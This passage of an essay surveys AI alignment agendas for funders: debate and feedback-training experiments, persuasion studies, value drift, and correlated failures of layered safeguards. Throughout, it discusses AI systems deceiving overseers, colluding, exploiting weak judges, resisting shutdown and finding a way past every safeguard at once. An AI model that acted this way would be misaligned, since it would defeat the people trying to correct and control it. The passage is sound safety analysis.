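A philosopher who had moved full time into AI safety replied to Dai that every agenda may leave the same problem unsolved because nobody knows how to solve it. The philosopher had considered working on Dai's questions but chose something else. Derek Parfit, for example, spent decades trying to settle the foundations of ethics and persuaded few of his colleagues. In some areas, such as the ethics of creating new people, philosophers have proved that every possible answer has some unwelcome implication.

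The philosopher hoped that AI assistants would speed things up by setting out every position with its objections and the replies to them. Dai answered that the number of arguments grows exponentially with each round of replies, so someone has to judge which ones to follow. People who have read the same arguments still disagree about the conclusion, and many would be tempted to let the AI decide.

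A problem can have few results because it is intractable or because few people have worked on it. A funder can partly tell which by asking how much effort people have already made. Philosophers have worked on the foundations of ethics for centuries without agreeing, which is good evidence that the subject is hard. The lack of progress on training an AI to tell manipulation from useful information is much weaker evidence of difficulty, because hardly anyone has tried.

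Some problems also don't need a complete solution. One of Dai's readers pointed out that quantum electrodynamics makes extremely accurate predictions even though physicists have never given it a fully consistent mathematical foundation. Alignment research might likewise make a lot of progress without settling the philosophy. Dai agreed that people might get lucky, but didn't want to rely on it.

*AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled* ranks three technical ways to make AI wiser, and finds that preparing AI to reason about philosophically complex, high-stakes questions would do the most good if it worked but is the least tractable. A funder who looked only at the size of the problem would choose this work, but the calculation above would also require multiplying its value by a small chance of progress.

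### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI decided that technical work was unlikely to succeed in time. Malo Bourgon wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute had changed its strategy in 2023. Soares had said in 2020 that a research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which suggested that less time remained.

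The other reason was that the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened a US Senate forum in 2023 by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI became more hopeful, relatively speaking, that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

Bourgon thought the new strategy, policy work, was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Soares had judged research agendas by whether they addressed the hardest problem, but MIRI chose its own next step by comparing the alternatives. It might have had to reject policy work as well if it had used an absolute standard.

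MIRI now aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If they won't agree to that yet, Bourgon wants them to build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. By the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) had published a draft international agreement and was studying how governments could monitor the chips used to train AI. It still supported a little technical alignment research. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly on governance.

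One colleague at MIRI disagreed with the change, writing that research was still what the institute did best. They did not want to rely on substantial regulation arriving within one to three years, and would have put more effort into safety standards and into persuading the people who run AI laboratories. One commenter outside MIRI thought the institute had given up on technical work too quickly. The commenter argued that the few people who had tried to understand alignment thought about it in similar ways, so their failures were weak evidence of what people with different ideas might achieve. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from technical research.

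Interest in a slowdown has grown since then. According to MIRI, by autumn 2026 heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible industry-wide slowdown. MIRI's influence on these calls is hard to judge because they came amid a resignation from Anthropic and a series of rogue AI incidents. Donors have also supported the new strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The gift shows that a funder can choose this option, but it isn't evidence that governments will agree to a halt.

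### How much time a slowdown would need to buy

Work toward a slowdown could compete with alignment research for money, but a slowdown could also help that research by giving researchers more time for both the shared problem and their own agendas. It would also give institutions time to adapt. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) warns that AI is advancing faster than existing institutions can respond, and notes that commercial aviation took 50 years to reduce its fatality rate about a hundredfold.

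Short pauses may be worth little. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai reasons that if many separate problems could each ruin the future, solving a few of them gains little while the rest remain. Suppose there are five such problems, each with the same independent chance of being solved. If a first pause raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of solving all five goes from 0.03 to 0.08. A much later pause that raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the chance of solving all five from 0.33 to 0.59.

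The difference matters to a funder deciding whether to pay for a campaign. Suppose a short slowdown would raise *s* from 0.5 to 0.55 and each of the three agendas' *q* by a tenth. The overall chance of success would rise from 0.248 to 0.294. A campaign that cost as much as the fourth agenda would need a better than even chance of bringing about the slowdown to be worth as much. If a very long halt would instead raise both *s* and the chance that some agenda then succeeds to 0.9, the overall chance would be 0.81, and the campaign would need less than a 5% chance of success to match the fourth agenda. It is therefore consistent for MIRI to expect its policy work to fail and still consider it the best use of its money.

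### Whether the outside options escape the objection

Governments are also run by unreliable humans. Officials can misjudge evidence or give in to pressure from companies and voters. If AI can manipulate the people who rate its answers, it can probably manipulate legislators too. A funder who halves their estimate of every alignment agenda's chance of success because people judge badly should therefore lower their estimate for governance as well.

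But the estimate for governance need not fall as much. To enforce a halt, inspectors mostly need to find large collections of chips and check what their owners are doing with them. That is difficult, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether an AI is secretly deceptive or what people would value after long reflection. Governments face a harder judgement when they decide whether to end the halt, and Bourgon concedes that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed.

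Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, would deal with this by enhancing human intelligence first, perhaps by copying people's minds into computers, and leaving alignment to the enhanced people. Bourgon thinks officials would find it easier to judge whether such a project had succeeded. One commenter objected that even the kindest person, given superhuman abilities and the equivalent of millions of years to act, might destroy everyone else by accident. Another replied that enhanced people should also be better at avoiding mistakes, and that enhancing many people slowly would stop any one of them from becoming too powerful. The proposal still depends on human values working well in situations no human has faced, the assumption Dai questions.

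Value drift can also happen without AI. New technology and economic competition change what people care about, and each generation replaces the one before. In 2017, Dai wrote about continually passing control to a future self "with few safeguards against value drift". Dai was too uncertain about ethics to want to make any values permanent, and so hoped to find a more trustworthy way of reflecting on them.

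Drift could get worse if AI changes society much faster than anyone learns how to protect what people value, and slowing AI would at least prevent that. But the longer a halt lasts, the more people's values may change in ordinary ways before it ends. A funder who rejects alignment agendas because values drift would need to explain why drift during a long halt is more acceptable. One possible answer is that people who regret a change during a halt can still try to reverse it, but may not get that chance once a powerful AI is acting on the wrong values.

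## Whether the objections apply to every agenda equally

A shared objection affects a ranking mainly when it weakens some agendas more than others, so a funder needs to know how exposed each agenda is. Exposure depends on how often the agenda relies on the thing that might fail, and on how much harm one failure would do before anybody could correct it. A plan that relies on human judgement a million times could be safer than one that relies on it once, if people can correct the small mistakes in the first plan but not a large one in the second.

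### Unreliable humans

Feedback training uses human judgement at every step, through people's ratings or the rules they write for an AI rater. Debate needs a person only at the end of each argument, and iterated amplification needs one in every round. Agent design needs human judgement mainly to define the goal.

Dale and Saad's doubts about human preferences concern the goal itself, so they apply at least partly to every agenda. Dale and Saad compare evolved moral beliefs to a belief acquired by swallowing a pill designed to create it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but a person who learns about the pill no longer has a good reason to hold it.

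The most ambitious version of the argument concludes that all human values are mistaken beyond repair. If so, nobody could give an AI the right goal under any agenda, and the objection would not favour one agenda over another. More modest versions conclude that only particular values are mistaken, such as the desire for retribution or the tendency to favour one's own species. Those values could be corrected, and agendas differ in how much correction they allow. Dale and Saad acknowledge that such arguments are extremely controversial, but think they matter even if unsound, because a capable AI might change its values after encountering one.

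Dale and Saad doubt that feedback training would prepare a system for these arguments. They think it would be foolhardy to base an important decision on how an ordinary adult with no training in the subject reacts to one. Iterated amplification has a different weakness because it needs tasks that people can split into parts. One copy of the assistant could check whether an argument is logically valid, but nobody has a standard way to divide up the harder question of how the argument bears on ethics, science and the theory of knowledge all at once. If developers write the goal themselves, which is closest to agent design, any mistake they make about what is right becomes part of the goal, and better reasoning would only help the system pursue that mistake more effectively.

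Dale and Saad's suggested patch is to train systems to ask an overseer for approval before any high-stakes action. This could limit the damage from a mistaken goal under several agendas. It would also make agent design depend on an overseer's judgement where it otherwise wouldn't.

Nobody can measure how often people are wrong about values, because there is no answer key. Experiments can measure how often they are wrong about facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. (The answer key came from other, high-quality human raters, so even this measurement rests on human judgement.)

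With five or six people rating each sentence, a majority vote raised human accuracy only to 80.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five people who are each right 75% of the time would have been right about 90% of the time. The raters must have tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, so a developer can't fix the problem just by hiring more raters.

On the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Feedback training can therefore reduce its exposure to the objection by asking people only about the cases they judge better than AI does.

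The researchers also tried giving people AI help with the hard sentences. Individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the web searches and quotations the AI had collected, but not its conclusions, were right 73.3% of the time. When people saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, so they gained little or nothing overall. After the raters had more practice, the searches and quotations, which had helped most, no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all.

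Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit in an older pair of experiments, reported in *Confirmation bias*. They told people that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, then tested two simple ways to help them check its answers. Neither helped overall, although reading arguments for both possible answers did help when the model was wrong. In one of the experiments, people did their own research online and became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study with more hopeful results and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

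People who supervise AI agents have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

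On questions of fact, then, feedback training is the most vulnerable to human error, and agent design is the least vulnerable because it asks people for so few judgements. The order is much less clear for mistakes about values. Jain and colleagues argue that people will always be the best judges of their own preferences, more or less by definition. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Dale and Saad's question of whether AI should aim at those preferences at all. If it shouldn't, an agenda that keeps consulting people at least gives them a chance to notice the mistake, while one that fixes the goal at the start may not.

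### Exploitable overseers

An unreliable overseer becomes exploitable when training rewards a system for winning that overseer's approval. Feedback training and debate both do this directly, although in debate an opponent has a reason to point out errors. In the simplest form of iterated amplification, the new assistant only imitates the person and the earlier assistants, so it gains nothing by being persuasive, though the assistants' mistakes can still mislead the person. Scientist AI is meant to avoid the incentive to win approval, since its training doesn't reward the effects of its predictions.

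Much of the evidence concerns whether an opponent helps. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them would know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about a subject. Each person chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate with three short turns on each side, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, true or false, to represent feedback training, where nobody argues back. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

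The gain from debate is large, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than chance. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the subject, so they were harder to help than neutral judges would have been. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people voted and the researchers weighted the votes.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar experiment using claims about COVID-19. People who read a debate went from 63.2% to 70.1% correct, while those who heard from a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Jain and colleagues also showed raters two opposing AI arguments about each sentence, but found no improvement over working alone. The raters may have ignored both arguments.

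Debate relies on the truth having an advantage, which seems to be small when nobody argues back. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models talk to 3,996 Americans about conspiracy theories they were unsure of. The models could raise belief in the theories as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after hearing the case for a conspiracy than after hearing the case against. But more people changed their minds by a large amount when the model argued against the theory, later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and models told to stick to accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies. Adding an opponent doesn't remove the problem. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that slanted presentation moved 369 judges'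 verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the slanted side, whether or not that side was right.

Developers who want to train a system on millions of debates will need AI judges for most of them, and those judges will often be weaker than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution before the weaker model judged it. Adding the critic improved three of the five judges' scores by 7 to 16 points but did not improve the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

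The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions less often once a critic was involved. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement over a single critique. If this holds more widely, developers could get most of the benefit by adding one critic to ordinary feedback training, and the two agendas would then differ little in their exposure to the objections.

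More argument did help in one case where the researchers trained the models instead of only testing them. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments, models exploited a weaker judge sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. At their best, models trained with debate answered 74.7% of problems correctly, against 72.6% for those trained on plain AI feedback. Training with the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate closed almost half of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy from falling later in training. This matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

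Reading a debate doesn't always make AI judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one set-up, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could have been due to chance. The capability gap between judge and debater probably matters too. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Engels and others examined four kinds of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate may therefore only postpone the problem of supervising stronger systems.

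People may be at a greater disadvantage to AI in persuasion than their scores in these experiments suggest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about another topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

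The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI only tied with them once the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Before that, it had been sending almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

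These results apply most directly to feedback training, in which a person reads one system's answer and no one challenges it. They are weaker evidence about debate, where an opponent with the same abilities could answer each claim. The conversations were also about government policies, and those questions have no answer key. A judge deciding whether a proof is correct may be harder to sway. If AI persuades mainly by how much it writes, limits on length may protect human judges, much as Kenton and colleagues' 150-word limit protected their AI judge.

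Interpretability lets researchers examine a system without relying on its writing, which may be persuasive but wrong, but they can still misread what they find inside it. If developers keep training a system until their tools find nothing wrong, they are in effect rewarding it for satisfying the tools, and it might exploit them as it might exploit any other overseer.

Agent design has no rater for the AI to please, at least while people do the research, but it could come to depend on overseers the AI can exploit if AI takes over the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training on human feedback pushes AI-written research towards whatever looks correct to reviewers, so its errors could be harder to spot than those in human research. AI systems might also produce alignment methods that rest on arguments people can't follow. A computer can check a formal proof, but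 someone still has to judge whether the theorem describes a real system.

### Value drift

Agendas differ in how closely they follow people's changing values. Developers who use feedback training collect new ratings for new models, so if raters' values change, later models' values will change too. Iterated amplification involves a person in every round, and any change in that person's values can pass into the next assistant. Agent design would mostly avoid this because the system would keep its original goal, but it would also keep any mistake in that goal, even after people had recognised it. Since some moral change is improvement, an agenda that prevents values from changing may also prevent them from improving.

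The AI's own values could also change. Dale and Saad worry that a system that behaved well throughout training might first encounter an argument against its values after release, accept it, and change its aims. Removing such arguments from the training data probably wouldn't help, because a capable system could work them out from facts about evolution. Training it to accept good arguments and reject bad ones is also hard, since nobody can anticipate every argument it will encounter and experts disagree about the known ones.

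This danger seems greatest for agendas that produce a system with goals and the freedom to reconsider them. Agent design would address it directly if it succeeded, since stable goals are part of what MIRI wanted. Scientist AI isn't supposed to have goals, although its designers could revise what they count as harmful. Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with varied moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. An argument that converted only one member would then usually lead to inaction, which people can correct later.

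*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) provides some evidence, from an experiment with 3,160 people, on whether AI changes people's views over several weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

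The covert chatbot could argue only when its user raised the subject, so the low figure may partly reflect how little people talk to chatbots about economic policy. That would be true outside an experiment too. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments in which people agree to a persuasive conversation probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users have such a conversation. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was no sign in the real world of the persuasive power that AI shows in studies.

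The effects of open persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

It is hard to forecast effects over decades from these results. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of the change relative to how widely people's views are spread. If it did this again every eight weeks and none of the effect faded, the total after ten years would be about 2.2 standard deviations, an enormous change. If the effect faded as quickly as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the total would level off at around 0.11 and stay there for as long as the chatbot kept arguing. The experiment ended after eight weeks, so it can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

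It also measured opinions about one policy rather than values. Someone might change their mind about a tax because they learned something new, and be glad they did. Neither persuasion study recorded whether people would have endorsed the change beforehand, so their results can't be used to distinguish drift from learning.

Human influence could also shrink without anybody arguing for it, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. An office might let AI draft its reports, then choose which reports to write, and later act on them. Each step saves time, and an office that refuses may lose business to one that doesn't. Eventually nobody remembers how to do the work, and the staff can no longer tell whether the AI is doing what they would have wanted. If the same thing happened across companies and governments, people would also lose the bargaining power that comes from institutions needing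 their labour.

Evidence supports some early parts of this process. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other research, people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. A study of real conversations with Claude found some in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less well matched to reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably.

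But these are studies of individuals over short periods. They don't show that the effects add up, that they spread from one person's habits to a whole institution, or that people couldn't reverse them after noticing. The persuasion experiment is no more informative on these points. The small effect of covert argument is reassuring about one way AI could change people's values, but it isn't evidence against change through convenience and competition. People's values would change a good deal over decades even without AI, and researchers have no world without AI to use as a comparison.

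A funder can therefore say which agendas would pass on drift in people's values, but not how much drift there will be. Agent design stops following people's values when they change, which is an advantage over feedback training if the values get worse and a disadvantage if they get better.

### Some exposure for all, equal exposure for none

Every objection applies to every agenda to some degree, but not equally. The best-supported difference is between feedback training and debate, because researchers have compared them directly, but debate's advantage varies with the judge and is sometimes absent. Few researchers have run comparable tests on the other agendas, so their entries in the table below are inferences from how they are meant to work.

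No agenda does best on everything. Agent design looks good on exploitable overseers and value drift largely because it settles the goal early, which is also why a mistaken goal would do so much harm. Feedback training looks bad on all three objections, yet it is the easiest to correct from one model to the next. A funder's choice will therefore depend on which objection seems most serious, and on whether people are likely to have time for corrections. (Similar ratings don't mean that two agendas would fail together, which is a separate question.)

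| Agenda | Unreliable humans | Exploitable overseers | Value drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | High: people's ratings or rules guide all of the training | High: training rewards approval, and nobody argues back | High: new ratings carry over any change in the raters' values |
| Debate | Medium: people only pick winners, but they often pick wrongly | Medium: an opponent can expose errors, but training still rewards winning over the judge | Medium: judges' values affect moral questions more than factual ones |
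| Iterated amplification | High: a person splits tasks and assembles answers in every round | Medium: imitation doesn't reward persuasion, but assistants' errors can mislead the person | High: each round can copy changes in the person's values |
| Interpretability | Medium: researchers decide what patterns mean and which are dangerous | Low to medium: it doesn't rely on what the AI tells people, but training against the tools could undermine them | Medium: researchers may spot changes in an AI, but their own idea of danger can shift |
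| Agent design | Low for everyday judgements, high for the goal: one mistake there affects everything | Low: the AI has no rater to please, unless AI systems do the research | Low: the system keeps its original goal, along with any mistakes in it |
| Scientist AI | Medium: designers decide which outcomes count as harmful | Low: training doesn't reward the effects of a prediction | Medium: the system has no goals to lose, but its designers' idea of harm can change |

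## Whether different agendas would fail at the same time

Two agendas can be equally vulnerable to an objection without failing at the same time. Suppose a house has two smoke alarms, and each fails one night in ten. If one runs on a battery and the other on mains power, they will rarely fail on the same night. If both run on mains power, a power cut disables both. Each alarm is just as reliable as before, but the family is far more likely to have no working alarm.

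Correlated failure, the tendency of several techniques to fail under the same conditions, is a problem for both funders and developers. A funder supporting several research projects hopes that at least one will produce a method that works, and a problem shared by all of them limits the chance of that. A developer may apply several finished methods to the same AI system, so that the system causes harm only if all of them fail.

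A funder choosing a portfolio of projects and a developer combining safeguards make similar calculations but have different requirements. The funder may be pleased with an even chance that something works, while the developer may need the chance that everything fails to be tiny. The developer's safeguards also have to work on the same system, whereas the funder's projects can be incompatible. However, the developer has the advantage of not needing to know which safeguard works.

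### Safeguards used together

Engineers call the layering of imperfect safeguards defence in depth. They often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only where the holes in every slice line up. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes all current techniques for managing AI risk as flawed, but says that layering them should give much stronger protection. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all said that they intend to use defence in depth, according to the science journalism website Foom. The philosopher Leonard Dung told Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about what this would mean for AI.

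Dung and the machine-learning researcher Florian Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together one time in ten, so nine of them are useless. A developer would then be better off with a single safeguard that failed one time in a hundred.

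Real safeguards presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a little correlation can undo most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose each of ten safeguards fails one time in ten, but one time in a hundred some condition defeats all ten at once. The chance of total failure is then about one in a hundred, a hundred million times higher than if the failures were independent. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce that risk, but one without it would halve the risk even if it failed half the time.

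A safeguard that fails more often can add more protection than one that fails less often, if its failures are less correlated with those of the safeguards already in place. Suppose a developer's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Safeguard X fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails. Safeguard Y fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing one. Adding X leaves a 5% chance that both safeguards fail, while adding Y leaves a 2% chance. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other techniques, even if they fail more often.

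Unlike an accidental fault, a misaligned AI might look for a way past every safeguard at once. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) concedes that a sufficiently powerful system might find one, which would make the failures perfectly correlated. It argues that this is unlikely because the system would not know exactly which defences people had prepared. That is a good reason to keep some safeguards secret, but it is less reassuring about published techniques, which a system may have encountered in training.

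### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

In October 2025, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques. Six have appeared already: feedback training in its human and AI versions, debate, iterated amplification, representation engineering and Scientist AI. The seventh is weak-to-strong generalization, in which developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements and hope that the model will outperform the supervisor, as it sometimes does in experiments. Dung and Mai did not assess agent design or methods such as monitoring, which limit the harm that an imperfectly aligned system can do.

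They asked whether each technique could fail under seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax, the cost in money, time or performance of making a system safe. Building nothing better than the AI of 2010 would be safe, for example, but few developers would accept the cost.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its capabilities jump suddenly.
- AI systems learn early in their development to pretend that they are aligned.
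- AI systems collude, for instance when one of them is supposed to be rating the other.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one study, models trained to write insecure code went on to behave badly in unrelated areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- AI systems generalize dangerously from their alignment training.

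In the table of Dung and Mai's verdicts below, "yes" means that the technique could fail under that condition.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking is hard | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
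| Weak-to-strong generalization | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The cheap techniques share almost all their failure modes. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization could all fail under the same five conditions, and the last two are also vulnerable to collusion. Dung and Mai trace this to the way companies now build models. A model first learns most of its abilities from a huge amount of text, and developers then adjust its behaviour using feedback from someone who has to be able to recognize good work. These techniques are also among the easiest to combine, so a developer could easily end up with three safeguards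 that fail under nearly the same conditions.

Dangerous generalization is the condition most likely to defeat several safeguards at once, since only Scientist AI, which isn't supposed to depend on alignment training, escapes it. (Soares's sharp left turn would be an extreme case.)

Dung and Mai consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification the least exposed, but both carry a high safety tax. They expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and amplification needs a person to split up every task. Companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to pay for either, so Dung and Mai suggest that governments fund them. Unlike the other six conditions, a high safety tax doesn't make a technique fail once it is in use, though it can stop a developer from adopting it, so someone who has already decided to accept the tax can ignore that column.

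A technique that nobody uses today can still be useful as a backup. Dung and Mai give the example of AI systems that begin to resist being switched off. It would then help developers to have another training method ready, such as one designed to produce agents that don't resist shutdown.

### Where the table and the text disagree

Dung and Mai's text doesn't always match their table. In the table, neither early deception nor collusion is a failure mode of iterated amplification, but they warn in the text that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. They later also count early deception as a possible problem for every technique except debate and Scientist AI. If the text is right, amplification has four failure modes instead of two.

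For Scientist AI, the table marks capability jumps as unclear, while the text concludes that they are a failure mode. A very capable system might develop goals even though nobody designed it to have any. It might also do great harm without goals, for instance if people misused it. Both disagreements between the table and the text remain in Dung and Mai's published version of July 2026.

The finding that the techniques with the fewest failure modes are costly also needs qualifying. Representation engineering has only two failure modes, which is fewer than amplification and no more than Scientist AI, if the text is right about those techniques. Yet the text describes it as a low-cost procedure with no evidence of a significant loss in performance.

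Dung and Mai recommend more work on combining representation engineering with debate. Debate could expose early deception, which might defeat representation engineering, while representation engineering could cope with most of the conditions that might defeat debate. But both are vulnerable to dangerous generalization. In representation engineering, training a model against its own internal patterns could teach it to deceive more effectively. Dung and Mai overlook this when they say that, of the weaknesses they compare, only early deception affects representation engineering.

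Representation engineering and Scientist AI complement each other better in theory, because they share no failure mode in either the table or the text. A developer might use representation engineering on an ordinary model and use a Scientist AI guardrail to vet its actions. But Dung and Mai think it will take substantial research to learn whether Scientist AI can be combined with ordinary training.

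All these verdicts are Dung and Mai's judgements, not measurements. Counting failure modes also ignores how likely each one is, so a technique with one very likely failure mode could be worse than a technique with five unlikely ones.

Two techniques with the same failure mode don't always fail together. Suppose both can fail only under a dangerous condition that arises one time in five, and each then has a separate 50% chance of failing. Each technique fails one time in ten overall, and both fail together one time in twenty. This is five times as often as if their failures were independent, but half as often as each technique fails.

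The seven conditions omit value drift, and adding it would count against iterated amplification, which looks good in the table. Human error appears mainly as the difficulty of checking work. Dung and Mai consider that difficulty irrelevant to amplification, where nobody has to grade finished work, but a person can also make mistakes when splitting up a task.

### Whether AI overseers make the same mistakes

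Nobody can yet measure whether whole agendas fail together, partly because some have never produced a working system at the scale of today's best models. Researchers have measured whether different language models make the same mistakes, which is a narrower question. The answer matters to any agenda that uses AI overseers, including AI feedback and debate with AI judges, because a developer might hope that one company's model will catch what another's misses.

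*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would probably agree more than 33% of the time. But the more accurate two models were, the more they agreed in their errors, even after the researchers controlled for models coming from the same company.

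An AI judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked down correct answers to questions the judges themselves got wrong. This is a bad sign for plans in which weaker overseers supervise stronger systems.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more two models agree than equally accurate independent models would. They divided this excess by the largest excess possible, so a score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a score of 1 means that they always agree. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them.

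AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. In weak-to-strong training, strong students gained more from weak supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. These are correlations from tests with short answers, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that similarity causes these effects.

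Later studies turned such correlations into an effective number of judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel carries about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2. With that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 2.6.

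The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimated that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had been equally accurate but independent. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli included many questions on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be cases where the models read a sentence differently from most people.

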